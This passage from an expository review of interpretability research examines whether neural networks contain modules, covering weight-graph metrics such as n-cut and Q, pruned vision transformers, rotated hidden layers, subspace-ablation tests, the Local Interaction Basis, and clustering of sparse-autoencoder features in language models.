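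Nobody appears to have published an n-cut or a *Q* for a weight-sparse language model, although the weights of Gao and colleagues' models are public. Such models would suit a weight graph better than dense transformers. Rotating their residual stream would fill in most of the zero weights, so its individual coordinates are not arbitrary and could serve as nodes. Sparse random graphs can have a high *Q* by chance, so a model's *Q* would need to be compared with that of shuffled copies with equally many zeros.

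The closest evidence comes from DeiT-III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet classification with all its weights. Zhang pruned most of the weights after this training, then trained the model further to recover accuracy. Zhang then clustered the weights of each MLP block and measured how far the n-cut fell below that of shuffled copies. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang also found the circuit behind the model's decision about that class, at the same level of agreement with each model's own decisions.

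| | Dense | 70% of weights removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-cut, amount below shuffled copies | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Average circuit, share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Nodes common to nearly all circuits, relative to circuit size | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.197 |

Pruning made the weights more modular compared with chance, but the circuits became slightly larger and shared slightly more of their nodes. The circuits contained about 3 and 9 times fewer weights, but pruning had removed weights throughout the model, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights was no smaller. Most of the added modularity came from which weights pruning had removed. When the shuffled copies kept the zeros in place, the difference at 70 percent pruning was only 0.33.

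Extra training alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points, but pruning added another 0.58. The result held for a second vision transformer and for several other ways of finding circuits. The main exception was that one of the models with 90 percent of its weights removed had circuits no different in size from the dense model's when Zhang replaced excluded activations with values from other images instead of averages.

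The circuits seem to contain what each class depends on. When Zhang pruned the model without further training, restoring the lost weights inside a class's own circuit undid 93 percent of the damage to that class. Restoring the same number of weights in other classes' circuits or among random nodes undid at most 42 percent. It is therefore unlikely that the circuits failed to shrink merely because the search found the wrong nodes.

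Zhang suspects that the results differ from those for Gao and colleagues' language models because of when the connections were limited. A model trained under a limit can organize its computation around the connections it has, while later pruning removes weights from a computation that developed without a limit. The models also differ in size, data and tasks, and the language models' circuits were smaller when measured by number of edges, which favours sparse models. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test the explanation directly.

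## Modules that do not line up with neurons

Sparse training discourages a network from spreading a computation over many neurons, but ordinary dense training has no comparable pressure. Two parts of a dense network can work separately while sharing every neuron, and a graph of neurons may not show this separation.

### A rotation that hides two channels

Take the six-unit network again, this time with no nonlinear function, and set its strong weights to 1 and its weak ones to 0. Output *e* then copies input *a* through hidden unit *c*, while *f* copies *b* through *d*. Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees:

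*c* = (*a* − *b*)/√2 and *d* = (*a* + *b*)/√2

The output layer can undo this, since (*c* + *d*)/√2 = *a* and (*d* − *c*)/√2 = *b*. The network computes exactly what it did before, but all eight weights now have the same absolute value.

| | Separate channels | Hidden layer rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute weights in each layer | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71, 0.71, 0.71 |
| n-cut of {*a*, *c*, *e*} and {*b*, *d*, *f*} | 0.00 | 1.00 |
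| *Q* | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| *C* | 1.00 | 0.50 |

A better clustering algorithm would not help, because no division of the rotated graph has a *Q* above 0 and no division into two groups has an n-cut below 1.00.

Removing single units is just as misleading. Without *c*, both outputs become (*a* + *b*)/2, so *c* seems to contribute equally to both channels. But *a* has its own direction, an equal mix of *c* and *d*. Removing that direction sets *e* to 0 and leaves *f* unchanged.

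Training may not favour the readable version, with separate channels, over the mixed one, since a rotation leaves an L2 penalty unchanged. An L1 penalty would favour the separate channels, because it is 4 for them and 5.66 for the mixed version. The linear networks in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* also stayed mixed.

### Where a network is free to rotate

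Any linear transformation of a linear hidden layer's activations leaves the network's output unchanged if the next layer undoes it. The residual stream has the same freedom, which is why the coupling coefficient between heads compares directions rather than coordinates. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that this freedom also exists inside an attention head, because the matrix that computes the head's values and the matrix that writes them to the stream affect the output only through their product.

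A ReLU removes most of this freedom. Suppose *c* and *d* are ReLU units and the inputs are *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. In the separate version, the outputs are 0 and 1. In the rotated version, the ReLU changes *c* from −0.71 to 0, so both outputs become 0.5. Apart from reordering units and rescaling them one at a time, few changes leave the function the same for every input.

Some freedom returns if only the inputs in the dataset matter. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues call two ReLU units synchronized if they are always on or off together. If *a* and *b* are always positive, *c* can carry 2*a* + *b* and *d* can carry *a* + 2*b*, and the output layer can still recover both. A third of the connection strength then crosses between the two channels, even though they are perfectly separate.

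A wider layer can also avoid the restriction. Since ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) = *x*, a pair of ReLU units can pass on any signal intact, including a rotated one. ReLU units therefore make modules more likely to line up with neurons but don't guarantee it.

### Units, rotations and linear maps

Saha and colleagues turned this idea into a test with three levels. At each level, they look for a map that sorts a layer's activations into a block of coordinates for task A, a block for task B and a remainder. At the first level, the map can only reorder the units. At the second, it can also rotate them, and at the third, it can also stretch and shear them, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches.

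The third level matters when the directions of two signals are not at right angles. If *c* carries *a* + *b* and *d* carries *b*, the directions for *a* and *b* are 45 degrees apart. No rotation can put them on separate axes, but a linear map that subtracts *d* from *c* can.

To find the blocks in recurrent networks, the researchers record activations on both tasks and train the map together with two linear readouts. One readout is trained to produce the answers to task A from block A alone, and the other to produce the answers to task B from block B alone. The researchers then run the network on new trials. At every time step, they set one block to zero, map the result back to the original units and let the network continue.

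A double-dissociation index summarizes the damage from removing each of two blocks. It equals the smaller of the two intended losses of accuracy minus the larger of the two side effects, or 0 if the difference is negative. In one experiment, a network sees noisy motion and colour and has to report whichever one a signal indicates. Removing the motion block lowered accuracy on motion from 87 to 51 percent and on colour only to 84 percent. Removing the colour block lowered accuracy on colour from 87 to 56 percent and on motion only to 85 percent. The smaller intended loss is 31 points and the larger side effect is 3, so the index is about 0.28. Guessing gives 50 percent accuracy, so a perfect separation would score about 0.37.

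The main experiment used networks of 256 units that had each learned eleven tasks. Saha and colleagues compared two tasks with nothing in common: pointing away from a stimulus and choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1.

| Network and tasks | Units | Rotations | Linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
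| Softplus, pointing away and choosing the stronger | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, pointing away and choosing the stronger | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

In the softplus network, assigning each unit to the task that made its activity vary more was enough to separate the tasks. In the tanh network, the same method failed, and a search for a better assignment reached only 0.08. An experimenter who removed groups of neurons would have concluded that the tanh network is not modular. The networks may differ because tanh is almost linear near 0, so weakly active units can mix signals nearly as freely as linear ones.

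The softplus network's lower score for linear maps must come from the search or from chance, because every rotation is also a permitted linear map.

### Could the search create the separation?

The search is given both tasks and has tens of thousands of adjustable numbers, so it might create a separation that the network does not have. The training objective does not directly reward selective damage, but the researchers estimated that damage every 100 epochs and kept the map that did best. The linear-map scores for the eleven-task networks are also the highest across all the block sizes and stretching limits they tried, so the scores are probably somewhat optimistic.

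Testing on new trials rules out a map that fits only the recorded trials, but ruling out a map that relies on some other difference between the tasks requires separate controls.

Two of these controls used the motion and colour networks. Random maps that stretch space exactly as much as the learned ones had an average index of 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers had 0.010, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps. Flexibility alone evidently does not produce a high index. But shuffled answers are a weak control, since no block of activations can predict them.

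Pairs of real tasks that share most of their computation are a harder control. In one pair, both tasks required choosing the stronger of two stimuli, but only one had a delay between them. In another, the second task also required ignoring a distracting input. The best linear maps reached only 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks, even though the search had real answers to learn from.

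The input signals that specify which task to perform are unlikely to explain the result alone. Each of the eleven tasks has its own signal, so removing the direction that carries one task's signal would stop only that task, even if the tasks shared everything else. But the overlapping tasks also have separate signals, and the search could not separate those tasks.

The controls are convincing evidence that the separation in the tanh networks is real. But each map separates only two chosen tasks, and Saha and colleagues leave open whether one map could separate many tasks at once. Some of what lies outside the two blocks also matters, since removing it all from the motion and colour networks lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points.

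### Content, style, grammar and meaning

For pretrained vision and language models, Saha and colleagues trained the map on pairs of examples. They repainted 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles, then trained one block to give similar values to images with the same content and another to images with the same style. For language, they used pairs of paraphrases and pairs of sentences with the same grammar but different words.

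They then checked which examples lay closest together in each block. The vision scores below are ratios, so a style ratio of 7 means that an image's nearest neighbours in the style block shared its style seven times as often as its nearest neighbours in the content block. The language scores give the right block's relative advantage over the wrong one in finding the single best match. Without any separation, the ratios would be 1 and the advantages 0.

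| Model | Score | Units | Rotations | Linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Base, a vision transformer | Style ratio | 1.1 | 7.2 | 16.1 |
| Swin-Base | Content ratio | 1.0 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | Grammar advantage | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | Meaning advantage | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Most other vision models showed a similar pattern, but in the ResNets the ratios stayed close to 1 even with linear maps. Random labels did not produce a separation in Swin-Base. Neither did an attempt to separate the exact content of digit images from the digit they show, which is impossible because the content determines the digit.

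The abstract describes these separations as results of ablation, but the experiments measure retrieval. They show that one can sort the information into separate blocks, not that the model uses the blocks separately. The difference can be large, as in Saha and colleagues' own recurrent networks, where single directions predicted the strength of the motion and colour signals well (*R*² of about 0.77), yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

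Linear maps widen the gap because they can magnify a faint signal until it dominates the distances within a block. Some maps for Swin-Base stretched certain directions about 10,000 times more than others. The results for rotations are lower but easier to interpret, since a rotation doesn't change the strength of any signal. The researchers acknowledge that the natural next experiment would be to remove the content block and test whether the model can still recognize textures but not objects.

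### Choosing a basis before drawing the graph

Saha and colleagues separate activations and do not measure connections. Another approach is to find better coordinates first and then build a graph with those coordinates as nodes. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried this without telling the method about any task:

1. In each layer, find the directions along which activations vary most across the dataset. Drop those with almost no variation and rescale the rest to vary equally.
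2. Working back from the output, measure how strongly each direction affects the next layer. Rotate the axes to line up with the strongest effects, and drop directions that have none.
3. Connect features in neighbouring layers by how much one typically influences the other.
4. Divide the graph with the Leiden algorithm, using the logarithms of these strengths.

In the rotated six-unit network, this method recovers both channels if *a* and *b* are independent and one varies more than the other. If they vary equally, every rotation fits equally well, so the method cannot determine which one is correct.

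The logarithms come from the companion paper by Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, which starts from the many ways to change a network's weights without changing its function. If two modules do not interact, a harmless change in one stays harmless whatever happens in the other. Each link between them can remove some of this freedom to change the weights. In the paper's rough estimate, the amount a link removes grows with the logarithm of its strength relative to a noise level, so two links at 10 times that level remove as much as one at 100 times.

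Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that training may favour modular networks, because theory predicts a bias toward solutions with more of this freedom. The argument is heuristic and assumes all else is equal, and they concede that most good solutions might still be non-modular.

The basis helped in some toy models. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues found that in small CIFAR-10 classifiers it always needed fewer connections to preserve accuracy than the directions from step 1 alone, and about 25 between each pair of layers were enough. It also concentrated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer. When they replaced the value along such a direction with the average for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent, which supports their interpretation of the direction.

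Modules were harder to find in five small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 113. The transformers solve this task with waves of several frequencies, so one would expect a module for each frequency. The researchers got the clearest separation from a model they describe as cherry-picked, after adjusting the resolution of the clustering. The groups in the other models were less clear, and the researchers concluded that the clustering was not reliable.

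The method found no modularity in GPT-2 small. The first four directions it found in a middle layer mostly tracked a token's position in the text, and most others had no clear meaning. This is weak evidence that GPT-2 has no modules, because the clustering was unreliable even where the researchers knew which groups to expect. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that language models violate their assumption that a layer's features form a basis. A model that uses superposition has more features than the layer has dimensions, which is more than a basis can contain.

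### Features that occur together

Sparse autoencoders do not have that limit. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature is a direction in activation space and is usually easier to interpret than a neuron.

Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, clustered about 16,000 features from a middle layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They linked features that were often active within the same 256 tokens of text, then applied spectral clustering. When they used two clusters, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they used three, the prose cluster split into one for dialogue and short messages and another for scientific papers.

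Features in the same cluster also tended to point in similar directions. The agreement was 74 standard deviations above chance in one test and 954 in another, though values this large are easy to reach with thousands of features. Some agreement is also expected, since features with similar directions tend to respond to similar activations.

These clusters group features by subject matter. Features for brackets and variable names will occur in the same documents whether or not either influences the other. Li and colleagues did not remove any clusters to test what they do. The clusters need such a test because co-occurrence was a poor guide for Llama's neurons.

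Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, linked features in neighbouring layers of the same model when their activations correlated above 0.9 across a prompt. They left out features active on many kinds of text and treated each connected set as a component. A prompt about China's capital gave one component for China and another for capital cities. When they removed the China component, the model's top guesses became other capitals, such as Madrid and Warsaw.

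They then removed one component and amplified another, for example replacing China with Nigeria, and counted how often the model's answer fitted the replacement.

| Task | New subject | New relation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results are good evidence that the subject and the relation have separable effects on the answer, but the verb results show that this does not hold for every task. Deng and colleagues also chose components partly by the effect of removing them, which favours components that work well in the later tests. High correlations are easy to get within one short prompt. Two features active only on the word "China" correlate almost perfectly even if neither affects the other, so a component may be a set of responses to one word rather than a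 chain of computation.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that divides activation space into subspaces of several dimensions each, using only unlabelled data, which avoids the worry that knowledge of the tasks shaped the result. The subspaces were mostly interpretable, but the division is still too coarse.

It is not always necessary to replace neurons with new coordinates. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* cites work from 2026 in which circuits of ordinary neurons for subject–verb agreement were as small and as faithful as circuits of autoencoder features. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct activations, so its features may not be the parts the model uses to compute.
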